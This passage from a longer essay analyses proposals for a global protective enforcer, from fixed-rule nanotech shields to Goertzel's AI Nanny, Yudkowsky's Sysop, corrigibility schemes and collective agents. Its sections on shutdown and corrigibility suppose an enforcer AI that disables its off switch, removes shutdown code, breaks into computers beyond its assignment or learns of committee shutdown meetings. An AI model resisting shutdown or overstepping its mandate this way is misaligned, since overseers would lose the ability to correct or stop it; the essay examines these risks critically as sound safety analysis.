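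The book also describes a much smaller fixed-rule device, a sealed laboratory in which people could experiment safely with replicators. The workspace would be no wider than a human hair. If anything punctured the layers of sensors around it, a charge would heat the contents past the melting point of every possible substance. A false alarm would destroy only one tiny laboratory, so the builders could make the sensors extremely sensitive.

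A full shield against nanotechnology would be far harder to specify, because it would have to cope with everything an intelligent enemy could build. Drexler suggested that engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems could test shields against threats inside the sealed laboratories. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineering, one year of it would give the defenders a million years' worth of progress. He thought this might be enough for a reliable shield against all physically possible threats.

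Tests can only show that a shield defeats the threats the testers have produced. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that no other threats exist, and therefore that the shield's list will never need another entry. Drexler's comparison with white blood cells also suggests something more flexible than a closed list, since immune systems learn to recognize new germs.

In a mailing-list exchange in August 1997, Sandberg said that active shields looked feasible, given natural immune systems, but were unlikely to be perfect. Bostrom asked what would happen if the parasites were designed rather than evolved, but added that the defence would be designed too, which might cancel the attacker's advantage. With a closed list, any such balance would be temporary, because attackers could keep designing after the defenders had stopped.

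Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, later revived the proposal as a network of automatic monitors. The network would keep its data confidential unless the data met clear criteria, or "tripwires", that people had agreed on beforehand. The monitors would also watch each other and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. To earn public trust, the builders would develop the system in the open and release it everywhere at once. Peterson and colleagues want to avoid centralized solutions, yet they say the network would maintain an effective monopoly of force. That monopoly would make it a singleton, even if its parts were widely distributed.

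### When it is cheaper to decide in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is whether the law's content is decided before people act, by lawmakers, or afterwards, by a court. Rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to study the problem first, while standards usually take more effort to use, because drivers and judges must work out each time what reasonable care requires.

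Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. If a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard but saves *s* each time it is used, it is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds *R*/*s*. For example, if it cost an extra $10 million to research and test a trigger, and each automatic check saved $100 compared with a human review, the rule would pay for itself after 100,000 cases. An enforcer that screened every order for synthetic DNA might reach that number quickly. For an experiment that someone attempts twice in a decade, it would make more sense to wait and judge each attempt.

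This calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes, which for a protective enforcer could far outweigh the cost of administration. Most of what the enforcer monitors will be ordinary, recurring activity, which fixed triggers can sort through with little effort. The case that matters most may come up only once, in a form nobody has studied, and the reasons for judging after the fact are strongest there.

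But the enforcer must judge a plot before the attack, whereas a court can usually wait until the harm has happened. If the enforcer would have only a few minutes to judge, it may be worth deciding in advance how to handle even a rare case.

Kaplow also warns against confusing when a law's content is set with how detailed it is. Simple rules often catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, but a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. For example, a rule against making dangerous DNA could exempt licensed vaccine laboratories. So when an enforcer stops the wrong people, the problem may be that its rules are too crude, not that they were fixed in advance. More detail doesn't help with dangers that nobody knew about when the rules were fixed.

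### How a closed list goes wrong

Even a complete list of dangerous methods would become incomplete as new methods appeared. If the number of methods grew by 2% a year, the list would cover only 1/1.02^*t* of them after *t* years. It would omit about 18% of methods after 10 years, half after about 35 years (*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.02), and about 86% after a century. At a growth rate of 7%, it would omit half after about ten years.

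The 2% growth rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. The percentages may also make the list look safer than it is. If the list began with 1,000 methods, 20 would be missing from it after the first year, and an attacker who had read the list would need only one of those 20.

Many dangerous methods depend on the same materials. A rule triggered by any unauthorized stock of highly enriched uranium would cover bomb designs that nobody had thought of when the list was finalized. A list of scarce materials should therefore become outdated much more slowly than a list of devices, at least until someone finds a way to do without the materials.

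The builders could also reverse the default, so that the enforcer stopped everything not on a list of permitted activities. It would then block new dangers automatically, but it would block new medicines and crops too. If the number of harmless methods also grew by 2% a year, then after 35 years the enforcer would forbid half of them.

Harmless acts can match a trigger under either arrangement. A laboratory that orders part of a virus to test a vaccine may place the same order as one planning an attack. An inspector could ask what the order was for, but a fixed enforcer can take an explanation into account only if its builders foresaw that kind of explanation and provided a way to verify it.

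As with the panopticon's false alarms, the harm depends on the response, which might only delay the vaccine or might destroy the laboratory. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* recounts an objection from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who thought that an immune system against nanotechnology would itself be dangerous. Such a shield might attack harmless organisms because they resembled an entry on its list, much as in an autoimmune disease. Limiting the enforcer to reversible responses would be safer, though these might be too slow to stop a fast-spreading threat.

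### Faulty sensors and nuclear warnings

A fixed enforcer responds to its sensor readings, which may be wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

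If the Soviet Union had used a rule that answered any detected launch with a nuclear strike, the false alarm caused by clouds would have started a war. Drexler's missile shield would have ignored the same alarm because five missiles are not a massive flight, and a rule that required confirmation from ground radar would also have prevented a strike. The people writing the rules could therefore have included part of Petrov's reasoning, if they had thought of it. But it is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a new instrument is behaving strangely.

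The incident is weaker evidence for human judgement than people often suppose. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he could not launch anything. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might still have concluded that it was a false alarm. He later said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even, so another sensible officer could have decided differently.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says that it entered service in 1985, as does IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarizes a *Wired* interview with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich. The Citizen's opinion article *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* gives the date as 1983.

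Perimeter's sensors monitored Soviet territory for the tremors, flashes and pressure waves of nuclear explosions. If the leadership was dead, the system could fire command missiles that would broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which would then take off even if their crews had died.

In Yarynich's account, a senior official had to activate Perimeter during a crisis. The system then checked whether nuclear weapons had exploded and whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch passed to the duty officers in a protected bunker (three of them, according to Beudot). The fixed rules determined when the officers received this authority, and the officers then decided whether to launch.

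WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article as saying that the Soviets built the system to deter themselves. A leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, because the country could still strike back if the warning proved true and he was killed. If this account is right, one advantage of a dependable automatic system is that it can relieve people of the pressure to act on poor evidence. The account also shows that the designers did not trust the sensors enough to leave out the officers.

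But Perimeter had an easier problem than a protective singleton would have. It looked for nuclear explosions, which are much easier to detect than someone planning an attack at home, and it could wait for them because its purpose was to retaliate. Its sensors and officers never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well either would have performed. Much of the public account depends on the recollections of a few former insiders.

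### Keeping to the letter of the rule

People who can inspect a list can also look for ways around it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoided the reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to do this for the purpose of evading a report. A court can judge someone's purpose, but a fixed enforcer could only add another pattern to its list, such as several deposits in one week, which customers could avoid by spreading their deposits over a month. Attackers might also use the list to trigger enforcement against others, for instance by hiding a forbidden material in a rival's factory. Keeping the list secret would make both tricks harder, but outsiders could no longer check what the enforcer would do.

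The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a computer program, shows how expensive it can be when the wording of a rule differs from its intention. The fund ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under its terms, the code took priority over any plain-language description of the fund. Anyone could read the code before investing.

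On 17 June 2016, an unknown attacker began to drain the fund. When an investor withdrew money, the fund's program sent the payment before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker wrote a second program that requested another payment as soon as each one arrived. Because the balance had not yet changed, the new request met the conditions and the fund paid again. In this way the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth at least $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the terms of the code made the withdrawals legitimate.

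Another part of the code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, while Ethereum's developers and users argued about what to do. On 20 July most of them switched to a revised version of the ledger, which moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority thought nobody should alter the record and continued with the original version, now called Ethereum Classic.

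The code had run exactly as written. Thousands of investors had a financial reason to look for mistakes in it, and programmers had publicly discussed this type of flaw shortly before the attack. Open inspection therefore can't be relied on to make a fixed enforcer safe, especially since a list of rules for the physical world would have to cover far more than a few financial transactions. The DAO's rules were also less fixed than they looked, because the people who ran the computers could agree to override them.

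A protective singleton might offer no such escape, because if its builders had sealed the list, no community of operators could reverse a mistake. Ethereum's users also had about a month to act and could return what the investors had lost, but nobody could bring back the victims of an epidemic. Users who objected to the decision could keep their own version of the ledger, an option that people living under an enforcer on Earth would not have.

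## Enforcement by an autonomous AI

A fixed enforcer fails in cases its builders did not foresee, whereas an autonomous AI could judge those cases as they arise. It might recognize that an unlisted experiment is dangerous by working out what the experiment would do. It could check a vaccine laboratory's reason for ordering part of a virus, and accept the reason if it is true. It could also fit its response to the case, sending an inspector where a cruder system would destroy the building.

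How mildly the AI would respond depends on its goal. Suppose an order for viral DNA has a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to a plot that would kill a billion people, and an inspection would expose 99.9% of such plots, leaving a risk of 1 in 100 million. If the AI's goal is to choose the least harmful response that brings the risk below 1 in 10 million, it will only inspect the laboratory. But if its goal is to minimize expected deaths, the risk remaining after an inspection amounts to ten expected deaths (a billion divided by 100 million), so it would bomb the laboratory instead if that would kill fewer than ten people.

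Wide discretion also gives up the guarantees of a simple fixed list. A plausible lie could deceive the AI, and the AI would have a reason to acquire more computers or territory if they helped it reach its goal. Much therefore depends on what the AI may do, who sets its goal and when its mandate ends. The main proposals differ on all three.

### The Sysop

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined the system with the widest mandate in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a superintelligence that would act as the operating system of the solar system, and later of all human space. He called it the Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks.

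Yudkowsky arrived at this idea by considering the alternative, a future of many independent communities, each with its own superintelligent AI. Most of these AIs might be benevolent, but sooner or later somebody would build an aggressor, and it would take over everyone who lacked perfect defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, for example, the chance of at least one aggressor would reach about 50% after 69 AIs. But if defences were perfect, a ruler could create and torture trillions of conscious minds, and outsiders could do nothing to stop it.

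The Sysop would prevent such things and otherwise let people do what they liked with the matter they controlled. Someone who tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, and said his point was that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome. He also expected the Sysop to offer each person then alive a six-billionth share of the solar system if they agreed to become a computer-based mind, and he suggested tracking property rights from then on. Bostrom lists control over territory among a singleton's powers.

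Programmers would build a benevolent AI and leave it to decide whether the Sysop should exist. The AI would create a Sysop only if it predicted good results. If it concluded that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, it would favour many independent civilizations. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insisted that the AI's values should not be a collection of ideas its programmers happen to like. He pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for deriving those values from humanity's wishes.

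The Sysop has no fixed term. It would presumably rule for as long as it judged that it should, so if its reasoning were wrong, people might have no way to end its rule. Yudkowsky later lost the confidence he had in 2001. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he criticized his younger self for not saying "Stop" even after noticing how hard it was to make AI friendly. He explained that he had not felt, on a gut level, that nature was allowed to kill him.

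### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to build the benevolent, self-improving superintelligence that Yudkowsky wanted. He proposed a guardian that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked on the problem. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a transformation of the world by intelligence far beyond the human level, until people knew how to make it go well.

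Goertzel's AI Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level. It would connect to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide and control a massive force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would have explicit goals and choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel describes the Nanny as only mildly superhuman, but also suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes.

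He lists seven aspects of the goals that its builders would program into it:

| Goal | What it would do, and where it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A strong inhibition against modifying its own goals | It keeps a good goal in place, but also a mistaken one |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence | It keeps the AI close to the version that people have tested |
| Cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | It makes the Nanny's rule temporary, provided that a suitable successor exists |
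| Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common resources | It goes far beyond protection and could justify intervening almost anywhere |
| Prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals | It supplies the ban on dangerous technology, but could also cover a device for switching the Nanny off |
| A strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance | It gives the public a sort of veto, which the AI has to predict |
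| Be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals | It allows people to correct the AI by argument, but the AI decides whether they are right |

The builders would set these goals. Goertzel recognized that they might secretly add an override that made the Nanny obey only them. He argued that this would put the builders in danger, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. He also thought an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk of a secret override.

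His argument for building a Nanny has five premises. Halting the exponential advance of technology is not feasible, small groups will be able to do more and more damage with technology, and people will be less and less able to monitor it. A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably produced a good Singularity, and restricting new technology permanently or for a very long time would be undesirable.

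The argument depends on people being unable to slow technology enough themselves, not just unable to halt it, because otherwise a Nanny would not be worth its risks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to slow AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040. The group agrees with Goertzel that people can't prevent superintelligence for good, but thinks they can delay it. If the group is right, governments could gain some of the time a Nanny would provide, though far less than 200 years, without handing control to a machine. The final premise is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

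Goertzel says he chose 200 years for convenience. People could launch the Nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved at the end. He accepts that if people solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, although his wording, "within 200 years", seems to permit an earlier handover.

The handover is a harder problem than the length of the term. The Nanny exists to hold back technology such as a more intelligent successor, yet it would eventually have to let someone build one and then decide whether a mind superior to its own was safe. Two centuries of protected research might make that judgment possible, but the arrangement postpones the problem of trusting a superior mind and leaves it to the Nanny.

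### Sovereign AIs and AI in human hands

Goertzel's Nanny would itself govern, but an AI could also work for people who govern. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) lists both options. A fast takeoff is a sudden rise in an AI's abilities that leaves people little time to react. Dewey expects that many AI projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for robust methods of control, so one careful project would not make the world safe.

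He finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage. A sovereign AI is a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale. In an AI-empowered project, people use an AI's abilities to deal with the danger but make the decisions themselves.

A sovereign AI would follow the goal its builders gave it and would step down only if that goal required it. The staff of an AI-empowered project could change the AI's instructions or shut the project down once the danger had passed, but they could also use the AI against their political opponents. Keeping people in charge makes a mistaken goal easier to correct but leaves everyone else more exposed to the ambitions of whoever runs the project.

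Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort the options by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They describe four groups of global solutions: banning advanced AI, using the first superintelligent AI to prevent others, relying on a network of many AIs to police each other, and making humans part of the AI. They place the AI Nanny in the group with one dominant AI, but describe four levels of it, most of them much less intelligent than Goertzel's version.

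At the lowest level, a surveillance system with little intelligence enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. The next level is a large neural network, built by an international project, that relies more on a huge store of knowledge than on original reasoning. Turchin and colleagues also consider giving this job to an "AI king", a copy of a human mind that runs on very fast computers, which they concede would be controversial. AI police, a network of narrow AIs that each handle a limited task, are one level higher. Goertzel's superintelligence is at the top.

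An international body could set the rules for the simple surveillance system or the AI police, and could dissolve either one when it was no longer useful. An AI king might be harder to retire, since a human mind may not want to give up power.

### Systems that mainly give warnings

The most modest proposal leaves most of the action to people. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define an existential safety system as a somewhat autonomous organizational unit, made up of people, automated tools or both, that exists mainly to protect the public from dangers on the scale of human extinction. They think some government agencies may already qualify. Such a system doesn't need AI, but AI could process large amounts of data, run simulations and make judgements that would cost too much if people had to make them all.

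They give four examples of what such a system could do. It could monitor manufacturing around the world and warn the authorities if some group might soon be able to build a destructive technology easily. It could forecast dangerous inventions, or predict catastrophic conflicts between states, companies and AI systems. It could also help to issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems that had become dangerous, so that people could investigate them.

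A system that only gives warnings is not a singleton, because a government could ignore it. It would also be useless against a danger that developed faster than people could respond. Issuing shutdown commands to automated systems comes closer to enforcement, provided that the owners of those systems could not refuse the commands.

Critch and Krueger warn that a system that could monitor the whole world would be open to accidental or deliberate misuse of power. They expect strong pressure for politically diverse countries to govern it together, which would give those governments control over its mandate. If the countries could not agree, the system might not be built. The world would then have to accept more danger or give up valuable activities that are too risky without it. None of the examples includes an end date, but an agency that sends warnings should be easier to close than one that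 commands robots.

### How capable the enforcer must be

An AI that enforces a ban on superintelligence may have to be nearly superintelligent itself. The people it polices might have AIs almost as capable as the one they hope to build, and could use them to hide their work. But an enforcer capable enough to detect that work would be about as hard to control as the systems it was meant to stop.

Turchin and colleagues cite a version of this objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny would be harder still. Commenting on the forum LessWrong, where Althaus (2011) had shared Goertzel's proposal in *LINK*, he wrote that the usual difficulties of friendly AI applied to a Nanny with similar strength, and that its builders would also be asking it to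 grant a specific wish.

Goertzel found it "wholly implausible" that a Nanny could be the harder project. An AI that repeatedly redesigns itself must keep its goals intact each time, whereas the Nanny would barely change. This advantage removes one difficulty, but the builders must still choose the right goals, make sure the AI interprets them as intended, and find a way to correct it if they are wrong. Goertzel agrees that people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. But an AI that behaves well when people can easily overrule it may behave differently once they can't.

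Asked how a Nanny would notice that somebody was building an AI smarter than itself, he replied that it would be like a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison suggests that the Nanny could catch offenders, but it also illustrates the difficulty, because the people who are supposed to correct the Nanny would be among the chimps. Even if the Nanny judged everything well, it would still be unclear whether people can rightly be ruled by a mind whose reasoning they cannot follow.

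Turchin and colleagues accept that a Nanny as intelligent as Goertzel's would have the same control problems as any other powerful AI. They suggest a "Goldilocks" path, in which a weaker Nanny might be strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

Such a path is most plausible if the enforcer acts early. An inspector can detect enriched uranium without being a better physicist than the bomb-maker. Similarly, a fairly simple AI could look for large collections of chips and unusual electricity use, and stop a project before it produced anything superintelligent. If it acted too late, it would have to contain a superintelligent system that could plan around it.

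According to Turchin and colleagues' summary, Dewey distinguishes proactive AIs, which prevent anyone from creating other AIs, from reactive ones, which only limit the danger when another AI takes off. A reactive enforcer would let other people continue their research, but it would have to cope with an AI whose abilities were already rising quickly, so it would probably need to be much more capable than a proactive one. A proactive enforcer could be less intelligent, but it would have to interfere with many projects that might never have become dangerous.

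The reply to the dilemma is therefore reasonable as long as building superintelligence requires a lot of visible equipment. If a few ordinary computers were enough, the enforcer's builders would be under pressure to make it smarter. A narrow system also loses much of the benefit that judgement was supposed to bring. An AI that can spot a forbidden data centre may fail to recognise that a new physics experiment is dangerous. Human experts could assess unfamiliar cases, but they would be slower than an AI.

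Turchin and colleagues also suggest that builders could keep a Nanny limited by assembling it from many opaque neural networks, which would prevent it from improving itself, and that its enormous size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. But opacity might not prevent self-improvement. Engineers routinely improve neural networks by training them more, without understanding how they work inside, and an AI with the same tools might be able to do this too. Opacity would also make it harder for inspectors to tell what the system was trying to achieve.

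### Why an enforcer might resist shutdown

Suppose an enforcer's goal is to minimize the risk of a global catastrophe. It estimates that this risk is 1% a year while it is running and would be 10% if it were off, so it expects a year's shutdown to add 9 percentage points to the risk. If disabling its off switch would add less than 9 points in some other way, disabling the switch would serve its goal. The more an enforcer reduces the risk, the stronger its reason to resist being shut down.

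This reasoning applies even to an AI without greed or a fear of death, because devotion to its goal could lead it to resist shutdown. Goertzel rejects the worry that a Nanny would become a selfish dictator, on the grounds that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2001. They may be right, but an AI that power does not corrupt could still resist shutdown to pursue its goal.

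Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to AIs that compete with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. But the off switch matters to an AI that has a goal and can foresee the results of a shutdown, whether or not it has rivals.

People would most want to stop the enforcer if they had given it the wrong goal, but it would have reason to resist them, just as it would with a good goal. The Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals would make the mistake even harder to correct. Goertzel wrote only "Oops" in reply to the possibility that someone would discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

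An enforcer's goal could also give it a reason to exceed its authority. If people told it to inspect one laboratory, it might also break into the suppliers' computers to better estimate the danger. A more capable enforcer would not necessarily respect the limits of its assignment, and it would have more ways around them.

### What corrigibility would require

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected, altered or shut down. A corrigible enforcer would not tamper with its off switch, or deceive or pressure its operators into keeping it running. It would also have to keep the switch working and make sure that any AI it built was corrigible too.

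One approach is to make the AI indifferent to shutdown by giving it credit for the success it would lose. In the example, that credit would equal 9 percentage points of risk. With less credit, the AI would still prefer to stay on, and with more, it would have a reason to provoke its operators into shutting it down. The right amount would change whenever the AI's estimates changed. Even a perfectly indifferent AI might let the off switch stop working, since it would gain nothing by maintaining it.

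Another approach is to give the AI a reason to want correction. Yudkowsky's 2001 book contains an early design for an AI that improves itself about 1,000 times on a normal day. If it made 50,000 improvements without human approval, its goals would make further improvement undesirable, and it would call its programmers. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut itself down. If it still reached 51,050, separate code would force a shutdown.

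Yudkowsky expected forced shutdowns to work only on fairly immature AIs, because a more advanced one might notice the shutdown code and remove it. After that point, "safeguards must be cooperative", meaning that the AI's own goals must justify them. In his design, the AI accepts a pause because it knows that it is fallible and too much unsupervised growth might make it less friendly. The Nanny's open-mindedness about its goals would work in a similar way.

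This approach is weak because it depends on the AI believing that its overseers might know better. An AI as far above humans as humans are above apes could reasonably conclude that its overseers seldom do. Goertzel acknowledges the related risk that the Nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded and then keep its other errors.

Even an AI that is willing to be shut down needs overseers who are able to shut it down. Critch and Krueger suggest giving each member of a diverse governing committee the authority to start a shutdown. They also imagine a member who suspects that the AI has gone wrong but is afraid to propose a shutdown, because the AI might find out and make itself harder to stop. The committee would therefore need to meet in private. As a backup, designers could try to make the AI ignore anything it learned about these meetings, though the members might then fail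 to notice leaks.

Giving every member an off switch is risky when the AI is guarding the world. If each of 20 members had an independent 1% chance per year of stopping it by mistake or for a bribe, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year would be 18%. With 8,000 attempted attacks a year, as in the panopticon example, less than a minute without protection could use up the risk allowed for a whole year.

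A simpler system on standby would help, such as one that applied a fixed list of triggers until people had repaired the AI. It would miss new dangers, but it might be good enough for a few weeks. It would also weaken the AI's reason to resist being shut down. If the standby system could hold the risk at 2% a year, the AI would expect a year's shutdown to add 1 percentage point of risk instead of 9.

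## Enforcement by a collective agent or a merged mind

People could enforce the rules themselves, with many minds acting together as the enforcer, instead of leaving enforcement to an AI that a committee can switch off. Designs for this differ mainly in how closely they link the minds. The loosest is a moral code with no headquarters, whose followers reward each other and shun everyone else. A world state links minds more closely, because its officials act in its name and must carry out its decisions. The tightest design is a group of people whose brains exchange thoughts directly.

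### A moral code that enforces itself

Bostrom expected such a code to spread through self-interest, but how much a person gains by adopting it depends on how many people already follow it and how well those followers can recognize outsiders. He gave no numbers, but a simple model shows how the two conditions interact.

Suppose preferential treatment would be worth *b* a year to each follower if everyone followed the code, and is worth *pb* when only a fraction *p* of people do. Following the code costs *c* a year, which includes both the activities a person gives up and the effort of checking on others. Followers recognize an outsider with probability *d*, and otherwise treat the outsider as one of their own. A follower then gets *pb* − *c* and an outsider gets (1 − *d*)*pb*. Joining is in an outsider's interest if *dpb* > *c*, or

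*p* > *c*/(*db*).

If *b* is $10,000, *c* is $2,000 and *d* is 80%, the threshold is 25%. When 30% of people follow the code, an outsider who joins gains $2,400 in better treatment and comes out $400 ahead. When only 20% follow it, an outsider who joins gains $1,600 and ends up $400 behind. The same calculation applies to existing followers, so below the threshold they do better by leaving. Each departure makes the code less valuable to the rest, so more people leave until only those willing to follow it at a loss remain. The founders would need conviction, subsidies or force to get the share of followers above 25%.

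Followers' ability to recognize outsiders matters as much as the number of followers. If they could recognize only half of all outsiders, the threshold would rise to 40%. If they could recognize fewer than 20%, joining would not be worthwhile even if everyone else had joined.

In this model, a code is also a poor defence against the people a protective singleton most needs to stop. Someone determined to destroy civilization would lose far more by obeying than any preferential treatment could make up for, so for that person *c* is larger than *db*, and no number of followers would make obeying worthwhile. Followers could still refuse to sell such a person rare materials. But if household goods were enough for an attack, followers would have to use force, and somebody would have to organize it.

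Such a code would also be hard to amend. If a new technology turned out to be dangerous, some followers might adopt a revised code that forbade it. If the others treated them as outsiders, the reformers would start far below the threshold, even if everyone would prefer the revised code once it was universal. A council with authority to announce amendments would solve this, but it would be something like a government.

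### When a group counts as one agent

Bostrom used the word "agency" broadly enough to include such a code. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more exact test in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. By their test, an agent has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and acts on its goals in light of its beliefs. A group is an agent if its organization lets it do this as a group, with beliefs and goals consistent enough for others to make sense of its actions.

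People who follow the same code may fail this test when they meet an invention the code doesn't cover, because they have no way to reach a joint judgement. A court or a security council can usually vote, but voting can commit a group to a set of judgements that no sensible person would hold at the same time.

Imagine three judges who may forbid an activity only if it can cause mass harm and it lacks adequate safeguards. They vote as follows:

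| | Can it cause mass harm? | Does it lack adequate safeguards? | Forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court as a whole finds that both conditions for a ban are met and still rejects the ban. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

Changing the voting threshold won't remove the problem if the court must answer every question and treats yes and no alike. In the court's case, three statements have two votes each: that the activity can cause mass harm, that it lacks safeguards, and that the court should not forbid it. If the court also counts all judges equally and applies the same rule to every question, it must treat these three statements the same way. If it adopts all three, it contradicts itself. If it adopts their opposites, it concludes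 that the activity cannot cause mass harm and has safeguards, but forbids it anyway. List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected, no rule that treats all members, all questions and both answers alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarizes their result.

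Every way out of this dilemma requires the court to give something up. It could vote on each of the two conditions separately and impose the ban if both win a majority. This would give it a reasoned decision that it could apply to later cases, but here it would forbid something that two of its three judges think it should allow. The procedure also encourages tactical voting, since Judge B could block the ban by pretending to doubt that the activity can cause mass harm.

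If the court votes only on the ban, it will respect the majority's verdict and remove Judge B's reason to pretend, but it will permit an activity that majorities of its judges consider dangerous and poorly guarded. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) quotes Pettit's view that voting on the conclusion contradicts premises the group endorses, while voting on the premises adopts a course most members reject.

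Which procedure bans more, and so might seem better for a protective enforcer, depends on the form of the rule. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A vote on the result grants the retrial, while votes on the two grounds refuse it. Likewise, if an enforcer had to forbid anything that could either start an epidemic or poison a water supply, voting on the result would lead to more bans. Under the "and" rule in the table, more bans come from voting on the conditions.

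The court could also require a larger majority, adopting a statement only if more than two-thirds of the judges voted for it. To adopt all three statements, it would then need at least one judge who accepted all three. No consistent judge does, because the statements contradict each other, so the court could never adopt them all. But it might often fail to reach a decision. With three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and in the example the court would reach no view on anything. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether an activity may go ahead while the court is deadlocked.

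Finally, the court could assign each question to the members with the relevant expertise. Biologists might decide whether a germ can cause mass harm, and engineers whether the laboratory is secure. This produces consistent decisions and uses expertise well, but a mistake by the biologists would directly affect the verdict.

List and Pettit argue from the dilemma that a group's mind is not just a summary of its members' minds, because a group that keeps its judgements consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Alexander and Morley (2021) dispute this step in *Accounting for groups*, arguing that the axioms behind it are not naturally read as descriptions of groups. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the theory bears on how to design institutions, not on whether group minds exist.

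The design of an enforcer does not depend on who is right about group minds. A laboratory needs to know whether the court will reason the same way in the next case, and that depends on the court's procedure. The dispute matters more for assigning blame, because if the court is itself an agent, it may be responsible for a wrongful ban that most of its judges opposed.

### Wendt's world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that the world will eventually become one such agent. He defines a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence in a society. By "legitimate" he means only that the people under the state accept its rule as right.

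A state is also what Wendt calls a corporate actor. Its members see themselves as a "we" and put the group's decisions above their private judgement, and this "group mind" allows the state to pursue goals of its own. A world state would be a person in the same sense, but it could still be quite decentralized. Countries could keep their cultures, economies and even their armies, and the world state would not need a single leader, as long as some procedure produced binding decisions about the use of force.

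Wendt first argues that states with no authority above them must arm themselves, and because better weapons win wars, they keep developing more destructive ones. In time no state can protect its people alone. But he doesn't think fear is enough to unite states. Nuclear deterrence can make a standoff between rivals tolerable, and states that would all be safer under a common power may not trust each other enough to create it.

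He therefore adds a second force, the philosopher Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. People want others to acknowledge them as subjects with rights, and will often risk their lives for it. An order that denies some people this status is unstable because those people will resist it. Where recognition is mutual, the parties gradually come to think of themselves as one group.

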